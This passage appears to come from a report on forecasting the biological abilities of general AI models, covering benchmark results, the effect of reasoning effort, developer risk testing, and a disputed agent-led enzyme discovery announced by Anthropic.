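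The jump from Opus 4.6 to the newer models is striking, but it can't be plotted on a scaling curve because the comparison includes no compute figures and mixes model generations, reasoning settings and ways of calling the models. The tests were small and included no comparison with specialised programs. Two copies of a Claude model graded the function answers. The models' wrong answers were worded as confidently as their correct ones.

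Some results depended heavily on reasoning effort. On the same 136 questions about the next amino acid, Fable 5.2 was right 25% of the time at low effort and 41% at high effort. Training compute was the same, so a forecast of a general model's biological ability also needs an assumption about how much compute the model will use per question.

General models have also improved at longer biological analyses. On the 129 problems in *GeneBench-Pro*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 8.9%, GPT-5.5 solved 12.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28.7%. The models often identified a warning sign in the data but did not adjust their analysis. All three predate the GPT-6 models.

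Developers of general models mostly judge biological risk by testing. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no greater chemical and biological risk than Mythos 5, another of its models, and kept the protections it had used for Opus 4.8. Comparing abilities directly avoids the weaknesses of a compute threshold, but it leaves the judgement to the company that wants to release the model.

The compute used to run a model can matter as much as the compute used to train it. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours, or roughly 20,000 agent-hours, and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind modern gene editing. Hunt (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that, as of early October, nobody knew what the system does.

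Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputes how original the discovery was. He told Hunt that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had steered the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team cannot read them, as reported in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Forecasters need to know how much people steered the search to judge how much of the result to credit to the model.
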